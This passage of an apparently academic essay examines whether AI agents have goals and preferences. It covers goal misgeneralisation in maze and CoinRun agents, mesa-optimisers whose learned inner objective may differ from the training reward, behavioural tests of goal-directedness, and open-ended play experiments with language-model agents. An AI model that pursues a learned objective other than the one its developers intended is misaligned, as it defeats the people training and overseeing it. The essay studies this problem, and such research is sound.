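*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general risk as a lemma: if training supports two substantially different goals equally well, the resulting agent may pursue the wrong one elsewhere. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a faulty idea of what is rewarding, more accurate predictions from its world model may only make it better at pursuing the wrong outcome.

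Agents trained in several stages can also keep goals from earlier stages. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then went through a second stage, usually with a different object as the goal. After training, the researchers put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

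Agents trained to find one object, such as a blue diamond, and then another, such as a red cross, were still attracted to the colour and shape of the first after the second stage of training. Their choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on part of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required this consistency, since the agents had learned to find one goal object at a time.

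It is harder to predict which features an agent will learn to pursue. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young also ran each training sequence only once, and their agents were small networks in simple mazes. Language models also go through several stages of training, so dispositions from earlier stages might persist in them, but these experiments can't show that they do.

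### Finding a target inside the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internal workings of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right of the maze. The researchers tested the network on about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner.

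The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, so it hadn't simply learned to go to the corner. Using three distances, including the straight-line distance to the cheese from where the network had to choose its route, the researchers could predict the outcome 82.4% of the time. Straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for the length of the walk. The network seems to have been drawn to cheese that was nearby on the screen, even when reaching it took a long detour.

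About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity marked the position of the cheese. They replaced this activity with activity recorded in a different maze. The network's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

The researchers could also often send the agent to a chosen area by raising just one of the 32,768 values at that stage of the network. With no cheese in the maze, they measured each edit's effect by the typical probability that the agent would take each correct step to a chosen square. Averaged over all the squares in a set of small mazes, this probability was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. It was higher still when they put real cheese on the square, so other parts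 of the network must also have been tracking the cheese.

This is stronger evidence of a goal than behaviour alone, because the researchers found a target inside the agent and moved it. But they changed the network's information about where the cheese was, without identifying what made it go to cheese. A similar edit to a person's beliefs could send them to the wrong restaurant without affecting their hunger. Finding the source of the attraction would mean, for example, making the network avoid cheese while still registering its position correctly.

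### Learned optimisation

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set a more demanding standard for having a goal. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, so it isn't an optimiser, but the person who designed it was one because they searched for a shape that would work.

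Training is also an optimiser, since it searches for network settings that earn a high reward. It might produce a network that runs its own search, and Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. The objective of this inner search is whatever led to high reward during training, and it may differ from the reward itself.

The CoinRun agents needn't be optimisers of this kind, because a set of learned reactions that usually moves the agent right would produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralisation can occur without an inner search, and that their experiments don't demonstrate one.

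Agents that adapt during play are better candidates for mesa-optimisation. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that networks trained to learn new tasks without changing their weights came closest to it. AdA is such a network, since it learns each new task using only its memory. However, it might just follow good habits for experimenting that it acquired in training, without comparing possible plans against an objective.

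Twin makes such comparisons when its harness searches for a winning route. But engineers built that search, so Twin as a whole can be an optimiser even if its language model contains no search.

To show that a network had learned to optimise within new games, researchers would need to find alternative plans inside it, something that scores them, and a link from the scores to its moves. The most convincing test would be to change how the network scores plans in a game it had never seen. An optimiser should then make competent plans for a different outcome.

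The Sokoban network studied by Bush and colleagues meets part of this standard. It forms plans that guide its moves, and these plans became readable during training at about the time the network began to benefit from extra thinking time. It even formed plans when walls appeared and disappeared during a level. But when the researchers made it take longer routes, those routes still put the boxes on their targets, so the aim stayed the same. The network might have a separate objective that scores plans, or it might only have a habit of connecting boxes to targets.

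An agent could have stable goals without running an internal search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether such a search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. Brown and Young's agents chose consistently between unfamiliar objects, and a researcher could predict those choices without finding a search inside the agents.

Even a proven optimiser could pursue a win condition for any of several reasons. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish an objective that training has built into a system from one that "points to" the system's understanding of what is wanted. A third possibility is that the system does what is wanted only as a means to something else. Their paper is about training objectives, but the distinction is also useful for unfamiliar games. An agent cannot have the win condition of an unseen game built in, but it may aim at whatever winning turns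 out to be, or treat winning as a means, as a tester playing for the $5 bonus might. Agents of either kind could make the same moves in ls20.

### Whether a borrowed goal can be one's own

An agent that wins the game ls20 gets its final aim from the designer, its orders to pursue that aim from the prompt, and its readiness to follow orders from training. A critic can fairly object that the agent therefore has no goal of its own.

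The usual reply is that human goals have outside origins too. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but it produced people who care about food and love and sometimes decide not to have children. Upbringing and employers supply many of our other aims. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution only as an evocative analogy, and they don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny. But the reply depends only on the modest point that if an outside origin disqualified a goal, nobody would have goals of their own.

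That seems enough to defeat the objection as it stands, but a stronger version concerns who controls the goal now. If somebody changed one word of the prompt, a model that follows instructions well would try to lose ls20 as efficiently as it had tried to win. ARC Prize could also have paid its human testers to lose, but only because they already wanted the money. We should therefore compare what makes each player follow the instruction. The testers did so partly because of wants that ARC Prize hadn't given them and couldn't remove by rewriting a sentence. The model does so because of a disposition left by training, and a win in ls20 reveals very little about that disposition.

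Goal misgeneralisation is not enough to show that an agent has a goal of its own. Nobody wanted the CoinRun agents to run past the coin, and the reward gave them no reason to, so they didn't get that aim from anyone. But a badly calibrated thermostat also holds a room at a temperature that nobody chose. Brown and Young found slightly better evidence, because their agents' earlier goals survived training towards something else, though ordinary habits can also survive retraining.

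## Tests of whether behaviour is directed at a goal

An agent that crosses a room and ends up at the door may have been trying to get there, but it may also have a habit of turning right or have come across the door while wandering. A recording of one trip looks the same in every case, so it can't show whether the agent had a goal. Some tests for a goal only require watching the agent, while others involve changing the situation to see whether the behaviour changes with it.

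### The intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes the *intentional stance*, a method people routinely use to predict each other's behaviour. The observer treats a system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. In Dennett's view, a system really has beliefs and desires if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and better than simpler methods do, because there is nothing more to having them.

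Someone who knew nothing about Twin's code could still predict much of its play in the five-tile game this way. Once Twin has learned that the green tile ends the level, the observer should expect it to take the shortest route there.

The usual objection to Dennett's account is that it makes goals too easy to have. As Stephen Stich notes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object qualifies if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it is rational. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives the example of a thermostat. On this account, it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted the room to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would warm the room.

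Dennett accepts that the thermostat qualifies, but puts it at the bottom of a scale with no sharp cutoff. Saying what the thermostat wants adds almost nothing, because the rule "switch on when cold" predicts its behaviour just as well. Its supposed beliefs are also barely about heat, since the same device could control the water level in a tank if it were connected differently. If engineers gave it more ways to sense and warm the room, the mechanical description would get longer, but "it keeps the room at 65" would still predict what it did.

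Bennett suggests a *unity condition*. An animal seeks food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells. A physiologist would find nothing common to these episodes that is absent from the animal's other behaviour, so only the goal unites them. A thermostat fails the condition because it does one thing for one reason, and its mechanism is enough to unite its behaviour.

Game learners can meet or fail this condition. Twin walks onto tiles in one game and clicks on them in another, and "it is trying to finish the level" describes both behaviours. Rudakov and colleagues' graph explorer also finishes a variety of games, but "it goes to the nearest action it hasn't tried" predicts its moves much better, including all the wasted ones. So the intentional stance distinguishes two players whose scores might be similar.

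### Ten steps to a door

An observer can judge which of two descriptions better predicts an agent's moves by comparing the probability each assigned to those moves before the agent made them.

Suppose a game has four direction buttons and 20 objects that an agent might be seeking, one of which is a door. The door is always ten steps from the start in a straight line, but its direction varies between layouts. The agent walks straight to it each time. One description is that the agent seeks the door in every layout and makes the right move 90% of the time. A rival description is that it has a fixed direction for each layout and presses that button 90% of the time.

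If the observer guesses the details correctly, both descriptions give ten correct steps a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But the goal description needs only one guess, with a 1 in 20 chance of picking the door. The rival needs a new guess for every layout, each with a 1 in 4 chance. Over n layouts, the probabilities are

goal: 1/20 × 0.9^(10n)

fixed directions: (1/4)^n × 0.9^(10n)

The reliability terms cancel, which leaves only the guesses.

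| Layouts seen | Chance of guessing the target | Chance of guessing every direction | Which description fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/20 | 1/4 | Directions, by 5 to 1 |
| 2 | 1/20 | 1/16 | Directions, by 1.25 to 1 |
| 3 | 1/20 | 1/64 | Goal, by 3.2 to 1 |
| 4 | 1/20 | 1/256 | Goal, by 12.8 to 1 |
| 7 | 1/20 | 1/16,384 | Goal, by about 820 to 1 |

A fixed direction therefore explains a single trip to the door better than a goal does, even if ten correct steps in a row look purposeful. The goal becomes the better explanation in the third layout because it accounts for all the trips together.

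This test works only if the door's position changes between layouts. If the door were always on the right, the rule "go right" would fit every layout with one guess and keep its 5 to 1 advantage however many layouts were observed. For the same reason, watching CoinRun agents in their training levels, where the coin was always at the right-hand end, could not have shown that they weren't after the coin.

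The layouts also have to be new to the agent. In layouts it trained on, training could have rewarded whichever direction led to the door, and following a large enough table of memorised directions would then look like pursuing a goal. In a new layout, a memorised direction would point at the door only by chance, so success in unseen games is better evidence of a goal than any amount of skill at familiar ones.

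However, the calculation can't separate seeking the door from a reflex of walking towards anything door-shaped, because the two predict the same trips.

### Measuring how well a goal fits

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the same idea into a general test. They compare two ways of describing a system: as a *device*, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an *agent*, which acts to achieve some goal. (This is a much narrower use of "agent" than the engineering one.) Each description starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then gives

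P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

In one test, a triangle moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle could respond only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different sets of rules. Described as an agent, it could seek any one of the balloons, with some errors.

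When the triangle ran in circles, its movement favoured the device description over the agent description by hundreds of millions to one. Following the walls also strongly favoured the device description, although an observer might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid them. A direct trip to the magenta balloon favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1. A clumsy trip to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps instead of 36, favoured the agent description by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the blue balloon was so hard to reach that a simple device would hardly ever get there.

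In another run the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned back for a different one. The agent description beat the device description by a huge margin if it allowed a change of goal, but lost to it otherwise. Agents learning a game change their targets whenever a guess about how to win fails, so an observer who allows them only one target per level could mistake intelligent revision for mechanical behaviour.

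MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure that doesn't need a list of possible devices. It compares the goal description with pure chance. The observer assumes that the agent values outcomes according to some utility function U and chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected U)

where β is how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at infinity it never makes a mistake. The observer uses whichever β fits best. *Maximum-entropy goal-directedness* is then the average, over the agent's behaviour, of

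log(probability the model gave to the chosen action) − log(probability of that action by chance)

added up over all its decisions.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure shows that the cheese controls the mouse's behaviour but not whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding it.

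By this measure, reaching an easy goal is little evidence that behaviour is directed at it. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area in a small grid game, even perfect play scored lower for that goal, because more ways of playing would have reached it. In ls20, finishing the first level is likewise weaker evidence than finishing a later one, because random play sometimes finishes the first.

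The observer also has to choose what the goal might be about. Any agent that never randomises gets a perfect score if the supposed goal is to perform exactly the actions it performs. A goal such as "press left, then right, then right again" restates the actions without explaining them. The goal has to concern something the actions bring about, such as where the square ends up. But if the observer leaves out what the agent is actually pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

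### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that a system isn't an agent just because it suits a goal. A rock may be the perfect shape to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop the water. They define an agent, again in the narrower sense, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

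They illustrate the definition with a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It ends up on the side it chooses 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%

of the time, and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If an experimenter made the mouse slip 75% of the time instead, those figures would swap. A mouse that knew about the change and wanted the cheese would start choosing left, whereas a mouse with a habit of going right would carry on.

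By this definition a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would keep switching on its heater even if someone altered the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together do qualify, because the designers would have built it differently for that heater. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained game-playing systems the same way. Training would have produced a different policy in a different game, but the finished policy no longer adapts.

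Systems that learn during play are an exception. If an experimenter swapped the left and right buttons halfway through a game, an agent with only fixed reactions would keep moving away from the door for the rest of the level. Twin's prediction would be wrong after one move, and it would then rewrite its rule for the buttons and plan a new route. Because Twin adapts during the game, it passes the test without any credit for how engineers built it.

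The test can also show which outcome the behaviour is directed at. If the buttons changed, the graph explorer would take different routes to the actions it hadn't tried. But if the designer changed what ends a level, the explorer would play exactly as before until the level happened to end, and would play the next level the same way. Its behaviour is therefore directed at trying new actions. Twin carries its test for winning from one level to the next, so changing what ends the first level changes how it plays the second.

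### Making the outcome worthless

Animal psychologists had developed a similar test, called *outcome devaluation*, by the 1980s. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food worthless to the rat and watches whether it still presses. The most common method, described in *Place vs. Response Learning*, is to follow the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill.

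The lever delivers no food during the final test, because a rat that pressed it and tasted the food it now dislikes could gradually learn to stop. Without that feedback, the rat can stop only by combining its knowledge that the lever brings this food with its knowledge that the food is now bad. A rat acting from habit keeps pressing, because nothing has weakened the link between seeing the lever and pressing it.

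Feeding the animal beforehand is a gentler method. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes of free access to either the flavour of drink they had been working for or a different flavour, which controlled for the effect of being full. Mice with limited training pressed less after having the flavour they had worked for than after having the other one, so their pressing was goal-directed.

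More practice can turn goal-directed behaviour into habit. According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), rats often stop working for a devalued food after moderate training but carry on after extensive training. Habits may be harder to produce in people. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, cite five failed attempts to produce them in healthy people through very long training.

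Nobody seems to have run this test on ARC-AGI-3, but a game version could work as follows:

1. *Learning.* Every level has a red door, which opens when the player steps on a plus sign, and a blue door, which opens when the player steps on a cross. Going through either one ends the level. The agent practises until it can use both.
2. *Devaluation.* The agent starts beside an open red door, with no plus sign or cross in sight. When it goes through, the level restarts instead of ending. This happens several times.
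3. *Test.* In new layouts with both doors, the plus sign is closer than the cross. The screen freezes as soon as the agent steps on either sign, so it never finds out what the doors now do.

*Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* scores rats with two levers using an index that would suit this test too:

(choices of the valued option − choices of the devalued option) ÷ total choices

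An agent that went to the cross in 18 of 20 layouts would score 0.8. An identical copy that had skipped the second stage should mostly go to the nearer plus sign. If it didn't, the agent might just prefer blue. Giving other copies either five or five hundred practice levels would show whether long practice produces habits.

Twin would probably pass, because after the first restart it would rule out the red door and plan a route to the blue one. A network with fixed weights and no memory of the second stage would have to fail, however well it had played, because it would have no record of the change.

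Making a rat ill changes what it wants, whereas the restarts in this test change only what the agent knows about red doors. To devalue winning itself, the experimenter could change the prompt to ask the agent to make the level last as long as possible, and see whether it stays away from both doors.

Language models pose a further problem because their training text describes experiments like these. Schulz and Scheuber warn that a model may respond as that text suggests a person would. They propose having other models predict the result beforehand and treating a correctly predicted result as uninformative. An unlabelled game makes such imitation harder, though a model could still recognise the design. Schulz and Scheuber also propose silencing the part of the network that links cues directly to responses, if researchers can find one, because this changes the network but not its input text.

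### Measurements on language models

An agent can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

One test of goal-directedness compares a model's result on a task with the result it should get if it fully used its skills, which is estimated from how well it does on each part of the task separately. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using an unreliable ruler. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm, and full use of the model's measured skill with the ruler should give 17 cm. If its actual tower is 16.5 cm, it has achieved 1.5 cm of the expected 2 cm improvement over random choice,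 so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

Most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1. All of them measured blocks fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then took only one measurement. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap.

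The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so the measure seems to capture something stable. But it only tests for pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers might take too few measurements because it is pursuing brevity, and it would then score low even though its behaviour was directed at a goal.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal square in small mazes, then rotated or reflected the mazes or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected how well it did, as one would expect of an agent seeking the square.

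Arghal and colleagues also included a key that opened nothing, much like a devalued outcome. The model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time, compared with about half the time for an indifferent agent. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal doesn't fully override this association.

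The researchers then trained classifiers to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze. Some would match by luck, but the result suggests that the model often headed for the goal using a faulty map. The evidence that the model uses this map is weaker. Altering the activity at a single layer did not change its moves, and the researchers had to alter every layer at once to change them.

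*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger evidence of this kind in a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The researchers gave the model programs to write in several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting something. They looked for an internal signal that appears before the model starts a step, is compatible with different ways of carrying out the step, and lasts until the step is done.

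Researchers found a signal for a language model's next step in 122 of its attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier text. More than 90% of the time, they could read the step from this signal three tokens before the model began to write it. When they copied the signal from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out the same step in C++ in up to 96% of cases. The code was different but did the same thing, so the signal must represent what to do and not which words to write.

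The signal lasts through each step, although this kind of network cannot hold a state for long. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task, compares it with what it has written so far, and does whatever is left. When they changed what the heads read partway through a step, the model switched to a different step. If game-playing models work the same way, much of what keeps them on task is in the prompt and the saved history. The coding models were also poor at persisting when researchers put obstacles in their way.

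That may make such goals easy to displace. *Technical Report* (2025) found that language-model agents that had to switch between goals stated their original goal less accurately the longer they had spent on another. Most of those that drifted from their original goal described a mixture of the two.

### What an agent could pass without

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that no test can settle exactly what the goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure and reflects only how well an observer's model fits the behaviour. In the door game, the goal might be reaching the door, finishing the level or finishing it in few moves. A new layout can distinguish any two of these, but there will always be other possible goals. This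 limits what an observer can claim, but some descriptions are still better than others, since the fixed directions still fail in the third layout.

It is harder to test whether a goal is the agent's own. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent will seem at least as directed at the intermediate outcome as at the final one. A person who plays ARC-AGI-3 only for the $5 bonus will therefore look at least as intent on winning as on the money. The tests can establish that an agent's play is organised around winning, but not whether winning is its own goal, because an agent that wins because its prompt tells it to could pass every one of them.

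These tests also don't show that anything matters to the agent. Lithium chloride changes a rat's behaviour because the rat can feel ill, and feeding changes it because the rat can be hungry. In the game, the experimenter only has to change what a door does or edit a sentence in the prompt. The agent may respond as flexibly as the rat even if no outcome leaves it better or worse off.

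## Preferences when no goal is set

Researchers can learn little about an agent's preferences from a game with a single win condition, such as ls20. To find out whether the agent ranks some outcomes above others, they can remove the goal and watch what it does, or offer it choices between things nobody has told it to value.

### What counts as a preference

A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes that is stable, guides choice, and holds across changes of wording and setting. Suppose an agent can spend an hour building, drawing or climbing. If it chooses building over drawing and drawing over climbing, it should also choose building over climbing. Choosing climbing over building would create a *cycle*, which is inconsistent with any ranking. The ranking should also hold when somebody lists the options in reverse, describes them in other words or offers them in a different world.

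A goal needs only one outcome, whereas a preference compares at least two. If an agent's only goal is to build and there are no blocks left, that goal gives it no reason to draw instead of climbing, but a preference for drawing would. A habit can produce equally regular choices, but it ties them to a cue, such as the lever a rat keeps pressing after it no longer wants the food.

*Sampling bias* can also mislead researchers about a language model's preferences. A model writes by repeatedly drawing the next piece of text from a set of probabilities, and some pieces come up often regardless of the outcome they would bring about. A model that answers "A" 80% of the time, whatever "A" stands for, will seem to favour whichever option the researcher gives that label.

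### Curiosity as a built-in ranking

Intrinsic motivation can replace a game's score with a reward that comes from the agent's own learning. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used a version based on prediction error. The agent predicts what each move will do and then receives

reward = −log p(φ(next screen) | current screen, move)

Here φ is a compressed summary of the screen, and p is the probability that the agent gave to the summary it actually got. A result it was sure of earns nothing, and a surprising one earns a lot. (In practice they used the squared distance between the predicted and actual summaries.)

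The researchers trained agents on this reward alone in simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. They hid the score from the agents, as well as the signal that a game had ended, since that signal can reveal what the designer wanted. With the better-performing kinds of summary, the agents still scored higher than random play in 70% to 75% of the Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.* they discovered 11 levels. When a curious agent controlled both sides of *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

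Burda and colleagues suggest that this works because game designers reward players for reaching new things. In *Breakout*, hitting more bricks leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. The agents also learned to avoid dying, since death sent them back to a beginning they already knew well. They were rewarded more for the unfamiliar than for the familiar, though someone watching might conclude that they preferred survival. If dying had opened a new level, they would presumably have sought it out.

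Prediction error has a weakness called the noisy-television problem. Suppose a television shows one of eight pictures at random whenever the agent presses a button. Even an agent that understands the television perfectly can only give each picture a probability of 1/8, so every press produces log₂ 8 = 3 bits of surprise. A lever that always shows the same picture might produce 3 bits on the first pull, but soon produces none.

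The researchers built such a television into a nine-room maze where the only external reward was in the room furthest from the start. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious ones typically learned to reach it every time. Adding the television slowed them drastically, although some curious agents eventually reached the reward consistently.

One remedy is to reward *learning progress*, the improvement in the agent's predictions:

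reward = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

The television then gives no reward once the agent has learned that the pictures are random, because its error has stopped falling. BOLD's *What AI researchers can learn from children’s learning* compares this with children, who don't get stuck watching static and seem to favour things that are neither fully predictable nor impossible to learn. Another remedy, from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), is to estimate how much of the error comes from randomness. Agents using that estimate did far better near a noisy television than agents rewarded for raw prediction error.

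This kind of curiosity comes close to a preference, since one formula ranks outcomes in dozens of different games. But engineers wrote that formula, and they trained a separate agent for nearly every game. An agent whose behavior showed a ranking that nobody had specified would be a more interesting case.

### Thirteen runs on an island

In *Is this machine playing?* (October 2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT put an AI coding assistant in charge of a body on a small simulated island. They gave it no task, score or win condition. The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and several raised platforms, the tallest of which was called the Spire. The agent received the position of everything as text. It could walk, stop, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects.

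In the main experiment, thirteen copies of the same agent each ran for thirty hours. The model was Claude Opus 4.7, and the harness was Anthropic's Claude Code with some additions. Every session opened with the word "Begin". Each hour, the harness cleared the model's conversation and reset the island. Only the agent's folder carried over, which contained a log of events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and anything else the agent had saved.

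The copies found many things to do. Agent 9 spent almost all of its fourth hour spelling its name in cubes. In the fifth, it accidentally threw the ring into the sea and built a heart out of blocks as a memorial to it. Later it hung a new ring on a ledge as a basketball hoop and set up ten blocks as bowling pins. Agent 12 drew figures on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly, an hourglass and a sailboat. Eight of the thirteen copies climbed the Spire, some within two hours and one only in the last hour.

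Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour has four marks of play described in research on humans and animals. The agents invented unnecessary rules, returned to old activities with variations, used objects in make-believe, and pursued goals that they readily changed or dropped. Agent 10, for instance, recorded fifty cycles of juggling two blocks, then noticed that all fifty had taken 2.4 seconds, less time than one proper throw takes to come down. It had been snatching the blocks back just after releasing them, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

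The researchers also had Claude Opus 5 rate runs by three Claude models for these four marks, without telling it which model produced each run. Opus 4.7's total score was about five times that of the much smaller Haiku 4.5. But the scale used ordinary human play as its standard, so a good imitation of human play would also score highly.

### What the agents learned

To test whether the agents had learned anything, the researchers gave them four tasks, with an hour for each. They compared the thirteen experienced agents with thirteen new copies whose memory files held only the original templates.

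| Task | New copies | After 30 hours on the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 3.5 objects on average | 10.3 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | More than half failed | 3 of 13 failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | About the same | About the same, but two agents managed only 4 blocks |

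The model's weights never changed, so the notes must have made the difference. The researchers confirmed this by deleting parts of the notes. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. When they erased every mention of this trick from agent 2's notes, the agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other tasks stayed the same.

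Some of the agents' notes made them perform worse. Agent 7 had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Its towers got taller after the researchers deleted this from its notes.

Six agents discovered that a block goes much higher when thrown mid-jump. Agent 1 took one minute to land a block on the Spire with its notes on this technique, and 19 minutes without them. The researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed the technique, because an AI model had added the rule while writing the code.

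These tests are good evidence that the agents learned from what they did, but much weaker evidence that they preferred doing it, since people also learn from work they would rather avoid.

The differences between the runs are hard to explain by preferences. All thirteen copies had the same model, island and starting notes, so agent 12 can't have started out liking drawing more than agent 9 did. They must have diverged by chance, and their notes could then have kept them on different paths. At the start of a session, agent 12 would go through its list of the figures it had already made, such as butterflies and sailboats, and pick one that was missing. Reading that list was probably a strong prompt to keep drawing.

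Agent 12 also never got onto a platform. Early on, it had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for getting over obstacles, and it later advised itself not to waste time trying. Its behavior therefore doesn't show that it disliked climbing, because a choice reveals a preference only between options that the chooser believes it has.

The researchers could have used their deletion method here too, by erasing agent 12's record of its drawings. If it had gone back to drawing anyway, the notes would be a less likely explanation. If it had taken up bowling instead, the notes would probably have been the main reason it kept drawing.

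### The text behind the play

Cloos and colleagues gave their agents quite a lot of direction, according to the appendices, although they describe their instructions as minimal. The system prompt told the agent that it was a being called Eko, living in its world, and that it should adopt the persona in a file named SOUL.md. That file included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily," and added that the agent loved exploring and learning new things. This text doesn't mention bowling, but it describes a character who would enjoy being on an island.

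The researchers therefore ran five more Opus 4.7 agents without SOUL.md, using a system prompt that did little more than identify the workspace and explain how to reach the island. The researchers saw no clear difference in the range of activities. They also ran five agents with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, all with the full persona. These ten agents did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files.

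The persona therefore seems to have been neither necessary nor sufficient for the wide range of activities. The other models also ran in their own companies' coding tools, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the models alone. The comparison without the persona is small and counts kinds of activity from a fixed list, so it could easily miss a change in how agents divided their time. The comparison also kept the memory templates, which included instructions to record hypotheses and what would confirm or refute them, a fairly direct suggestion to run experiments.

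The automatic prompts also stayed in place. Whenever the model ended its turn, the harness sent the message, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Some agents responded repeatedly with a single full stop and did nothing on the island. Agent 9 did this after building a spiral galaxy and announcing that it was resting at the edge. The researchers had introduced the hourly resets because agents left in one long session became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The agents had no way to stop for good, so the experiment can't show that they preferred activity to stopping.

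The wording of that reply creates a subtler problem, because for a model that follows instructions well, "do whatever you want" is an instruction to behave like something that wants things. Its training text contains many examples of people and fictional characters behaving this way, including castaways and children with building blocks.

Cloos and colleagues reply that copying memorised examples can't explain everything the agents did, because the island was new and the agents learned facts about it that they later used. This rules out rote copying, but the model could still be imitating people more loosely, by adapting what they do with balls and pins to a rock and some cubes.

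### Other agents left without tasks

Agents in other experiments have been much less playful. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models folders of realistic records from public services such as a hospital and a city budget office. Most of the models were small or old by late 2026. The prompts included "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task." In 80.3% of these open-ended runs, the agent wrote no file and kept going until it ran out of turns or time, although it could have ended the run itself. It usually spent the time reading, and often reread files. In 32.4% of runs, the agent said it needed an instruction.

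The models differed consistently. When Kozachek and Srivastava compared these runs with earlier ones in a nearly empty folder, the models that produced most in one setting tended to produce most in the other (rank correlation 0.79). But such consistency can have a shallow cause. Apertus-8B produced something in 90% of its runs with the records, though in more than half of its runs it wrote only boilerplate, such as generic template files. That looks more like a sampling bias towards writing files than a preference for any outcome.

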